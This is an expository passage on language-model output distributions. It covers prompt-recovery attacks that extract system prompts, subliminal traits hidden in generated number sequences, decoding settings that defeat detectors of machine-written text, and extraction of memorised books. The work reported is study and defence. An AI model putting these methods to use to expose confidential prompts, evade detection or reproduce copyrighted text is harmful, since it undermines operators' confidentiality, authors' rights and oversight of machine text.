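Each of these differences gives a linear equation in the entries of h. If h has D entries, D independent equations determine it, and h determines all the other probabilities. The list of log-probabilities may have 32,000 entries, but once the reference token's value is subtracted from each, the list can vary in only D independent ways.

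The toy network from earlier can serve as an example. Suppose its hidden state has two entries, a and b, and its token vectors are (3, 0) for "yes", (1, 0) for "no", (1, −2) for "indeed" and (0, −1) for the end marker. The logits were 6, 2, 0 and −1. With the end marker as the reference, the difference is 7 for "yes" and 3 for "no", which gives two equations:

3a + b = 7

a + b = 3

The solution is a = 2 and b = 1. For "indeed", a − b = 1, so "indeed" must be e (about 2.7) times as probable as the end marker. Its probability adds no information beyond the other two differences.

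An observer who doesn't know the token vectors can't solve for h, but the D differences contain the same information as h, and an inverter can learn to use them. Nazir and colleagues used 100 more tokens than the minimum because some token vectors are so similar that their equations are almost the same. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this reduced 32,000 numbers per step to about 4,200.

Since the compression loses nothing, PILS with one step should do about as well as the older method, and it did: the trained network recovered 24.3% of these short prompts exactly. The compressed distribution is the last hidden state in other coordinates, so this result also partly answers whether a prompt can be recovered from that state alone.

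Nazir and colleagues had Llama 2 Chat write greedily and recorded the compressed distribution at each step. Using more steps greatly improved recovery. They compared PILS with Output2prompt, a method from *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) that uses only text. Its inverter takes in many replies to ordinary queries, joined together. The table gives results for Llama 2 Chat on prompts from the same collection.

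| What the inverter receives | Method | Recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled text | Morris and colleagues | 0% | 65.1 |
| Many texts | Output2prompt | 21.1% | 79.5 |
| One distribution | Morris and colleagues | 23.4% | 75.8 |
| One distribution, compressed | PILS | 24.3% | 72.9 |
| 16 distributions | PILS | 40.5% | 84.2 |
| 64 distributions | PILS | 51.1% | 88.9 |

Some parts of a prompt seem to affect the probabilities strongly only when the reply reaches the subject they relate to. In one example, the inverter could not recover the words "felt" and "afraid" until the model had written several tokens. It recovered "afraid" when the model wrote "fear", which would also have been a clue to someone who saw only the text. It recovered "felt" when the model wrote "have", which is hardly a clue, so the inverter must have relied on the probabilities.

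Many texts can be more useful than one probability distribution for recovering a prompt. Output2prompt, which uses many texts, had a higher token F1 than either one-step method. It recovered 16.9% of the coding prompts exactly, while PILS recovered 3.2% with one step and 60.5% with 64 steps.

At one setting, PILS recovered 45.4% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat and 32.6% of prompts to the newer Llama 3 Instruct. Nazir and colleagues suspect that the newer model's more thorough training in safety and in following instructions explains the difference. Chat models learn not to repeat their prompts word for word, and PILS recovered more prompts, 51.2%, from the version of Llama 2 without chat training. These are all small models from 2023 and 2024, so the figures may not hold for the largest current ones.

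System prompts were also much harder to recover. PILS had a token F1 of 38.3 and 34.1 on two collections of them, compared with 88.9 on ordinary prompts. The inverter had been trained on ordinary prompts, and further training on 50 system prompts from each collection raised the scores to 50.7 and 43.7.

A disadvantage of probabilities for an inverter is that they are specific to a model. When Nazir and colleagues applied inverters trained on Llama 2 Chat to Mistral 7B Instruct, a model from another company, PILS had a token F1 of 37.7 and Output2prompt had 61.0. They suggest that PILS learned to use features of Llama 2's probabilities that Mistral's don't share. Text depends less on the model, since a reply about meditation suggests a question about meditation whichever model wrote it.

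### One text

An inverter may be unable to tell which prompt produced a single short text. For example, the prompts "3-1" and "1+1" both lead to the answer "2" (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*). Longer replies usually repeat some of the prompt's words or follow its structure, so they narrow the possibilities further.

Ye and colleagues built their inverter, Inv²A, around the model that wrote the text. They reasoned that a model trained to produce replies from prompts already contains much of what is needed to recover prompts from replies. Simply giving the reply back to the model did not work; in a trial with GPT-2, the resulting prompts had a BLEU score of 4.75 out of 100. Inv²A therefore puts a small trainable network, the encoder half of T5, in front of the unchanged model. The encoder turns the reply into a sequence of vectors,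 from which the model writes the prompt.

Training the encoder takes two stages. It first learns to give similar vectors to replies to the same prompt and different vectors to replies to different prompts, so that it ignores some of the randomness of sampling. It then learns from pairs of replies and known prompts. The method needs the model's weights, which anyone can download for open models.

Across eight collections of questions and instructions, Inv²A recovered an average of 10.43% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly from a single reply. Output2prompt, also limited to one reply, recovered 3.99%. For system prompts, both methods received eight replies to different queries. Inv²A recovered 2 out of 500 exactly (0.40%), and Output2prompt recovered none. The gist was much easier to recover, and Inv²A scored 94.2 out of 100 when GPT-4o rated how well its recovered system prompts matched the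 originals.

In the same comparison, the method of Morris and colleagues recovered only 0.05% of the ordinary prompts even though it had the probabilities, far below the 23.4% they had reported themselves. A likely reason is that Ye and colleagues trained the inverters on 15,000 prompts from each collection, less than a hundredth of the number in the original work. Distributions contain more information than single texts, but an inverter needs many examples to learn how to use it, while a pretrained network like T5 can already process words.

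Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained an inverter that predicts each token from the ones after it, so it can start from a reply and work back to the prompt. To make training data, they had the target model write up to 256 tokens starting from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary. They reversed the tokens in each text and trained a new network on the results in the usual way, then trained it briefly on 400 real prompts and the target model's replies. The method doesn't need the target's weights or probabilities, although recovering exact tokens requires its tokenizer.

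For replies from a small chat model, Qwen3-0.6B, the paper reports an "exact match" score of 64.77 for the backward model, against 25.44 for Output2prompt. This can't be the percentage of prompts recovered whole, because each of those would have a token F1 of 100, making the average token F1 at least 64.77, and the paper reports an average of 63.64. The score probably counts matching tokens in some way, so it isn't comparable with the rates for PILS or Inv²A. It still suggests that the backward model got more of the wording right than Output2prompt, at least on the 100 test prompts, though Output2prompt did slightly better on measures of similar meaning. For replies from Llama 2 Chat, which has a different tokenizer, the backward model's exact-match score was 17.

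Suhail and colleagues also found replies from the chat version of Qwen easier to invert than text from the base version, which scored 35.14. Nazir and colleagues had found the opposite for Llama 2. Perhaps a chat model's reply is easier for an inverter that has only text because it stays on the subject of the question, whereas a base model's text may change subject.

Sampling the backward model repeatedly gives several candidate prompts for one reply. In one example, the reply was a list of steps for learning about competitors' prices, and its first sentence repeated much of the question. One of seven candidates was the actual prompt, "How to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies?" Another asked what tactics a company could use to do this, and others asked about pricing strategies more generally. When the researchers gave recovered prompts to the target model, the new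 replies tended to resemble the original ones even where the recovered prompts differed from the actual ones. A single text often fits several prompts, with little to show which one was used.

### Many samples

More samples can separate prompts that one text leaves tied. Hu and colleagues prove that, in the limit, they single out the right one. Suppose a model with an unseen system prompt s* answers many queries, and an observer with access to the same model tries out other system prompts. For each candidate s, the observer calculates the average loss L(s), which is the average of −ln p(y | x, s) over the queries x and replies y. With unlimited data, this equals

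L(s) = L(s*) + D(s)

where D(s) is the KL divergence between the replies under s* and the replies under s, averaged over the queries. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The extension of the injectivity theorem to distributions rules that out for different prompts, with probability one. The true prompt therefore has a lower loss than any other.

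The number of samples this takes depends on the size of the divergence. Suppose an observer has narrowed the choice to two prompts, A and B, and considers them equally likely. The model answers "yes" or "no", and "yes" has a probability of 0.50 under A and 0.57 under B. Each "no" multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.50/0.43, or about 1.16, and each "yes" multiplies them by 0.50/0.57, or about 0.88. If A is the true prompt, the two answers are equally likely, and one of each raises the odds by only 2%.

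The KL divergence here is about 0.01 nats, which is how much the logarithm of the odds rises per sample on average. The logarithm of 100 to 1 odds is ln 100, or about 4.6, so the observer needs about 4.6/0.01 = 460 samples on average. In roughly one case in fifteen, the wrong prompt would still look more likely after 460 samples. The number of samples needed grows slowly with the number of candidates, because the odds multiply with each sample. Ruling out a million prompts that each differ from the true one by 0.01 nats would take only thousands of samples.

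A single sample therefore loses most of the distribution's information about the prompt, but many samples recover it. The proof assumes that the model samples at temperature 1 from the unaltered distribution. Top-k and top-p sampling remove improbable tokens, and no number of samples can recover their probabilities. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), repeating a query returns the same text and adds no information. Returning only text at temperature 0 therefore prevents anyone from estimating probabilities by repeating a query. Morris and colleagues called this the one foolproof way to protect a prompt, but the text itself can still reveal the prompt. For example, Llama 2 Chat, decoding greedily, produced the word "fear" in reply to a prompt that contained "afraid".

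### A prompt hidden in numbers

Hu and colleagues tested the idea on texts that seem unrelated to the prompt. They were studying subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first showed in 2025. In a typical case, researchers give a teacher model a system prompt to love cats and have it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers may then name cats as its favourite animal, although the training data never mentions cats.

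The experimenters used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four animals: cats, dogs, eagles and owls. For each animal, the model wrote 10,000 replies to requests to continue a number sequence. They removed badly formatted replies, so the data didn't quite meet the conditions of the proof. The experimenters then tried to recover the system prompt with a method called SALVE.

Searching through all possible prompts is infeasible, so SALVE first puts 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would be and changes them gradually until the model gives the number sequences a high probability. The model then puts these vectors into words, one sentence at a time. In each round, SALVE keeps the versions under which a sample of the number sequences is most probable. Like Inv²A, it requires the model's weights.

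In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal, though no recovered prompt was a perfect copy of the original. The original prompt for cats began "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." The best recovered version described an enthusiastic assistant with a profound love for cats. With the recovered prompts, the model named the target animal as its favourite 88% of the time, compared with 98% with the original prompts and 5% with the default one. Seven other search methods that did not put vectors into words never named the animal. Several found gibberish that made the numbers more probable than the default prompt did.

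The average loss on number sequences that the search had not used was 0.516 with the default prompt, 0.437 with the recovered prompts and 0.410 with the original ones. The recovered prompts thus closed about three-quarters of the gap between the default and original prompts. Since the original prompts fitted the numbers best, the data contained enough information to distinguish them from the recovered ones, but the search failed to find them.

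Students based on two Llama 3 models hardly changed their favourite animal after training on their teachers' numbers. The numbers still contained information about the teachers' favourite, because SALVE could recover prompts that named it. Hu and colleagues concluded that the students failed to learn the preference because of the usual training method. The Llama 3 students began to pick it up when the researchers added 16 random tokens to the students' system prompt, or trained only the vectors that represent input tokens.

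In a further experiment, the hidden prompt affected only the choice of texts. The researchers gave a small model a system prompt telling it always to agree with the user, then used its probabilities to select 25,000 pairs of better and worse replies from an existing collection of 740,000. The model wrote none of these replies. For most of the five models tested, at least one of three SALVE runs on the selected pairs produced a prompt that described always agreeing with the user, whereas runs on randomly chosen pairs almost always produced generic prompts.

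## Why the most probable text is not what a model usually writes

Every string distribution has a most probable text. In the toy example it is "yes", with a probability of 0.59, and greedy decoding finds it. The most probable text is often not a model's best answer, and lowering the temperature often doesn't bring the model's writing closer to that text. Researchers who searched for highly probable texts found empty ones and endless repetitions, in models that otherwise predict ordinary writing well.

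### Empty translations

Researchers first measured the problem precisely in translation. Translation programs commonly used beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps only the most probable few at each step. It can miss the most probable text by dropping a partial text that would have led to it. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) devised a search that always finds the most probable text. Each added token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, so a partial text can only become less probable as it grows. Their program can therefore abandon a partial text once it is less probable than the most probable complete translation found so far.

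"On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors: Cat Got Your Tongue?" used an exact search to find a model's most probable German translation for each of 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8% of them, that translation was empty, containing only an end marker. The exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, against 30.3 for a beam search that kept ten partial translations. The beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and its good translations depended on those misses. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was almost always empty.

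Stahlberg and Byrne saw this as a serious fault in the model. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue that a perfectly trained model could have the same problem. Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, but a small fraction of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead, such as an empty one. Each good abstract then has a probability of about 8 × 10^−31, so a bad text becomes the most probable one once more than 8 × 10^−30 of the examples are bad. If one example in a trillion were bad, a perfect model would rank a bad text first but write one only once in a trillion samples. If there were only 20 good texts, as for a short sentence to translate, more than a third of the examples would have to be bad before a bad text ranked first.

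On this account, the most probable reply should be empty more often for open-ended requests than for questions with a single answer. Yoshida and colleagues found this pattern in LLaMA-7B, a model Meta released in 2023. Its most probable reply was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions, and most of the exceptions were factual questions with one answer. The figure fell to 16% and 7.7% in two versions trained further on full replies. Errors in the model probably contribute as well, since the most probable translation was empty for only 25.8% of sentences in a larger and more carefully tuned translation model that Stahlberg and Byrne tested.

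### Typical texts

A biased coin shows how the most probable outcome can still almost never occur. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. Each sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are 17 trillion such sequences, and together they have a probability of 13%. About 94% of the time, the number of tails is between 5 and 15.

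Information theorists call such sequences typical. A sequence's loss is the negative logarithm of its probability. If there are exactly ten tails, the loss averages 0.325 nats per toss, which is also the coin's entropy, the average loss per toss in the long run. A sequence is typical if its average loss is close to the entropy. The sequence of 100 heads has an average loss of 0.105 nats, so it isn't typical. As the number of tosses grows, typical sequences account for nearly all the probability.

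The most probable text can also be better than typical samples. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. The most probable story has no mistakes, but samples contain ten on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. Searching for the most probable text removes faults that come in many forms, such as misspellings, but it can produce a fault that always takes the same form, such as an empty reply.

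Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* how far ordinary prose is from the most probable text. They had GPT-2 Large continue passages from the web and measured the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 12 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

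| Text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Sampling, unaltered | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Greedy decoding got stuck repeating phrases because each repetition made another more probable. People don't write like this, and Holtzman and colleagues suggest the reason is that people avoid stating the obvious, which keeps their words from being too predictable.

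Unaltered sampling had the opposite fault and produced incoherent text. Its samples had a perplexity of 22.73, compared with 12.38 for the human passages. The two figures would have been the same if GPT-2 had matched human writing exactly, so the gap comes from errors in the model. Holtzman and colleagues attributed the incoherence to the tens of thousands of improbable tokens at each step, whose combined probability was too high. If nonsensical tokens have a combined probability of 1% at every step, a text of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one.

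Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p sampling to cut off these tokens, and it brought both measures close to the human figures. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues later gave a theoretical reason why it works in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023). They proved that discarding every token below some probability can guarantee that every remaining token could occur in real text.

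### Repetition in current models

Better training data and larger models made loops less common, but loops returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of steps before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran nine open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. All nine models looped at low temperatures, and most looped more on hard problems than on easy ones. Several models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length rarely looped.

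OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose solutions it was trained on, looped in only 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. They describe one way such errors can produce a loop.

Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the right next step with probability 0.7 and restates a known fact with probability 0.3. The student has not learned which of five possible steps is right, so it gives each a probability of 0.14. Restating the fact is easy to learn, so it keeps its probability of 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore restates the fact and, because little has changed, is likely to restate it again. Sampling would try a new step 70% of the time, though usually a wrong one. When Pipis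 and colleagues trained small networks on a path-finding task with these proportions, the networks looped at low temperatures.

Pipis and colleagues call raising the temperature a stopgap. It removed most of the looping in the real models, but the students' responses were still much longer than the teacher's because it didn't correct the errors in the students' probabilities.

Commercial developers have taken similar precautions. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse reasoning. Some newer models ignore the setting. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports in a blog post that the same is true of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. Outside testers of these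 models can't choose the decoding rule, so they can't check whether a result depends on it.

### Temperature for tokens and for whole texts

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always lead to the most probable text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has ten equally likely continuations, so each text that begins with A has a probability of 0.06. B has two continuations, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, which give texts with probabilities 0.36 and 0.04. Greedy decoding picks A, so it produces a text with probability 0.06 instead of the one with probability 0.36. In the same way, it can miss a memorised passage that begins with a less probable token.

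A lower temperature doesn't help here. Dividing the logits by a temperature T is the same as raising each next-token probability to the power α = 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, α is 2, so 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16 before rescaling. The chance of B falls from 40% to 0.16/0.52, or 31%.

One could instead sharpen the string distribution by raising the probability of each whole text to the power α and rescaling the results. With α = 2, the ten texts that begin with A have a combined weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036, and the two that begin with B have 0.36² + 0.04² = 0.131, so the chance of B rises to 78%.

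| Decoding rule | Chance of B | Chance of the most probable text |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 40% | 36% |
| Temperature 0.5, each token sharpened | 31% | 30% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5, whole texts sharpened | 78% | 78% |

The two methods add and square in a different order. Sharpening tokens adds up the probabilities of all the texts that begin with A and squares the total, so ten improbable texts count as much as one that is ten times as probable. Sharpening texts squares each probability first and then adds the results, which favours a token that leads to a few highly probable texts. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two distributions differ in general and call the belief that they are the same a common misconception.

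Sampling from the sharpened string distribution is difficult because rescaling it would require the probability of every possible text. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only needs to compare two texts at a time. The algorithm starts with one text, proposes another, and accepts or rejects the change at random, with odds that depend on how probable the two texts are.

In the example, suppose each proposal is a completely new text sampled at temperature 1, and α is 2. The rule then always accepts a more probable text, and accepts a less probable one with a probability equal to its probability divided by that of the current text. A move from a text with probability 0.06 to the one with probability 0.36 is always accepted, and the reverse move is accepted one time in six. After many rounds, the current text is the one with probability 0.36 about 78% of the time.

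For real models, Karan and Du rewrite a text from a randomly chosen position onwards instead of starting again. They build the text in blocks of 192 tokens and propose ten rewrites after each block. Their method, which they call power sampling, involves no training and no checking of answers. They compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method they had applied to a set of mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in one attempt on tests of mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science (GPQA).

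| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling, a decoding rule that sharpens the distribution over whole texts, raised the mathematics score by 25 points without changing the network and came close to the effect of reinforcement learning. Lowering the ordinary temperature accounted for 19 of those points, and sharpening over whole texts added the other 6. Power sampling generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. When a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was right, it beat the reinforcement learning method GRPO, whose solutions were less varied.

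Later work has made the method more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) samples from the same distribution differently and reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe that the sharpened distribution differs from the original mainly at a few uncertain points, like the choice between A and B, and concentrate the proposals there.

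The gains haven't appeared everywhere. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's method to Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems. The method scored 13.75% on the 2025 problems, compared with 13.33% for greedy decoding, and 10.00% on the 2022–2024 problems, compared with 11.11%. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. This fits what earlier researchers found about highly probable texts. As α grows, the sharpened distribution concentrates on the single most probable text, even if that text is repetitive or empty. Karan and Du got their best results at α = 4 and warn that the highest probability doesn't necessarily mean the best reasoning.

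### Detecting machine-written text

Many programs that detect machine-written text rely on its being more predictable than human writing. GPT-2's greedy passages fit this idea, but its unaltered samples were less predictable than the human passages. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) tested how much detection depends on the decoding rule. They had one model, Llama-3.2-3B, write a counterpart to each of 2,000 human texts under 37 settings.

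One of their detectors, Binoculars, divides a text's average loss by an expected loss computed from two related models, and treats a low result as a sign of machine writing. The researchers measured its success by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen machine text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human text. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. A score near 0 means that the detector separates the two kinds of text well but ranks them in the wrong order.

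| Setting | Perplexity | AUROC of Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.99 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.94 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.97 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 0.02 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 108 | 0.07 |

The human texts had a perplexity of 14.3. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, and a penalty of 1.05 is mild. The network was the same in every row, so the difference between 0.99 and 0.02 comes entirely from the decoding rule. Researchers who tested only the first three settings could have concluded that Llama's writing is more predictable than human writing, but the last two settings give the opposite result.

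High temperatures and strong repetition penalties often produced nonsense, so the low scores don't mean that these texts would fool a reader. Dubois and colleagues note that a second threshold, for texts with unusually high scores, would let Binoculars detect the texts it had ranked the wrong way round. The problem was harder to fix for another detector, FastDetectGPT, whose AUROC with the mild repetition penalty was 0.44, close to guessing.

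Dubois and colleagues also trained a classifier on labelled examples. When its training texts were generated at temperatures above 1, it was right only 52% of the time on texts generated at temperatures below 1. Training on a mixture of all the settings raised accuracy to at least 95% on each of them, but that classifier's accuracy fell to 72% when the human texts were news articles from a different source.

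### Different texts at temperature 0

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same prompt should always give the same text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

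The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Computing each logit takes a very large number of such additions.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, the order in which numbers are added changes from one run to the next because a server processes requests in batches, and the software uses a different order for batches of different sizes. The size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the server. The lab rejects the common explanation that a graphics chip does many additions at once and they finish in an unpredictable order, because the operations that language models normally use to generate text give identical results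 when repeated on identical input. If the two highest logits are almost equal, the tiny change caused by a different order can swap them, and the rest of the text then follows from a different token.

Such swaps don't happen in every batch. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-8B was given one prompt, alone and in four kinds of batch. The text differed from the solo run only in a batch of eight, starting at token 58.

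Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. On a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from this and later work that exact reproducibility is a manageable engineering problem. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against making reproducibility the goal, because a single repeatable text hides how varied the model's distribution is.

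The claim that the network is deterministic therefore needs a qualification. As a mathematical function, f gives one distribution for each text. A server calculates something closer to f(x, b), where x is the text and b describes the batch. This is also deterministic, but a user controls only x, so the same text can give different distributions. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls only the draw, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out.

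Rounding differences usually change the distribution very little, but greedy decoding (temperature 0) can turn them into a different text. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4999 and 0.5001, and a change of batch alters the rounding enough to swap them. The first token's chance of being chosen rises from 0% to 100% under greedy decoding, but by only 0.02 percentage points under sampling. Temperature 0 removes the randomness of sampling, but it also makes the output most sensitive to rounding.

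The counts in the Feynman test are therefore not estimates of the model's probabilities. "Queens" appeared in 99.2% of the texts, but the two continuations must have had nearly equal probabilities at that point for rounding to change the outcome. Sampling at temperature 1 would have produced them about equally often.

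## Whether a model contains a copy of a book

Authors who sue AI companies often say that language models store copies of their books. The companies usually answer that a model contains only statistical correlations. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, contain no readable text, so researchers investigate by giving the model part of a book as a prompt. They can then look at the text the model writes next, or at the probability it gives to the book's next words.

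They call a passage memorised if training has made the model assign it an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to write out a memorised passage.

### Two tests for a memorised passage

Researchers call the older test discoverable extraction. They take a passage from the training data, often 100 tokens long, and give the model the first 50 tokens. The model continues the passage by choosing the most likely token at each step, and the passage counts as extracted only if the next 50 tokens match exactly. Developers often report the share of passages extracted when they release a model.

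Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced this yes-or-no result with a probability. Let p_z be the probability that the model, under a given decoding rule, continues the first part of passage z with exactly the second part. The chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p_z)^n, so the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p_z)^n. If that chance is at least p, the passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable. Solving for n gives the number of tries required:

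n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

Researchers can measure p_z without sampling because they already have the passage. They run the network over the whole passage once, which gives a next-token distribution at every position. They then adjust these distributions for the decoding rule, such as top-k, and multiply the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next. This takes about as much computation as the greedy test, but it works only for a known text, not for a kind of behaviour with no fixed wording. To check the formula, Hayes and colleagues generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched it.

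One of their examples shows how the two tests can give different results. They gave Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training passage. For each of the next 36 tokens, the correct token was the most probable one. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the rest of the output diverged from the original. The passage therefore failed the older test, and would fail it every time.

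With top-k sampling (k = 40, temperature 1), the same passage had a probability of 16.2%. Once sampling picked the second-ranked token, every remaining token of the passage ranked first again. Someone sampling from the model would need about 6 tries (1/0.162) on average to produce the passage. For a 90% chance of seeing it, they would need 14 tries (log(0.1)/log(0.838) = 13.03, rounded up).

Hayes and colleagues set no general limit on how many tries should count. A developer might accept that a stock phrase appears often, but a credit card number is different because a thief can check each candidate and needs only one to be right.

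### Whole books in open models

An average over random passages can hide a book that a model has memorised completely. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore measured p_z throughout individual books. They tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated ebooks that Meta and others used for training. They drew half the books at random and chose the rest, which included bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors suing Meta.

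For each book, the researchers took a window of 100 tokens, measured the probability of its second half given its first, then moved ten characters forward and repeated this to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 windows. A window counted as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. That is a demanding standard because the 50 tokens in the second half must have an average probability of about 87% each. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall in the second half of at least one extracted window.

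Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had 96.3% coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table shows coverage at stricter thresholds for this book and, for comparison, *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | p_z ≥ 1% | p_z ≥ 10% | p_z ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
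| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models were trained on both books. Coverage was low for most of the 200 books in most models, as it was for *Sandman Slim*, and only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet that model had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Low coverage doesn't rule out memorisation, because longer prompts can extract more of a book. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

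In these tests, every prompt comes from the book, so high coverage doesn't show that a model could write the book by itself. Plain sampling would almost certainly fail to reproduce it. If a book consisted of 2,000 consecutive stretches of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, sampling would produce the whole book without a mistake less than once in 10^44 attempts.

Cooper and colleagues used beam search instead. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a six-token prompt (a start marker and "Mr. and Mrs. D"), and the model produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book. The text scored 0.992 on a measure of matching words, where 1 is a perfect copy. Most of the differences were in formatting and British or American spelling, and a few one-line paragraphs were missing.

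The researchers first tried a handful of settings. The model tended to end the text at the end of a chapter, so their program replaced the end marker with the next chapter heading. The only text they supplied from the book was its opening words and the chapter headings, and a deterministic search can't produce 300 pages of a novel by luck.

### Copies with small changes

Requiring an exact match is too strict because it misses copies with small changes, such as "Mom" where the book has "Mum". Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 1 13B in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. The exact passage had a probability of 0.1431. The greedy continuation, which differed slightly from the book, had a probability of 0.1477, and a third version had 0.0671. These add up to 0.3579, so the probability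 that the model would write a recognisable version of the passage was at least two and a half times the probability of the exact passage.

The near-verbatim probability is the sum of the probabilities of all texts within a chosen distance of the original, such as five token insertions, deletions or replacements. There are too many such texts to add up their probabilities one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has over a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two positions. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, because a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.1% requires about 100,000 samples for a single passage.

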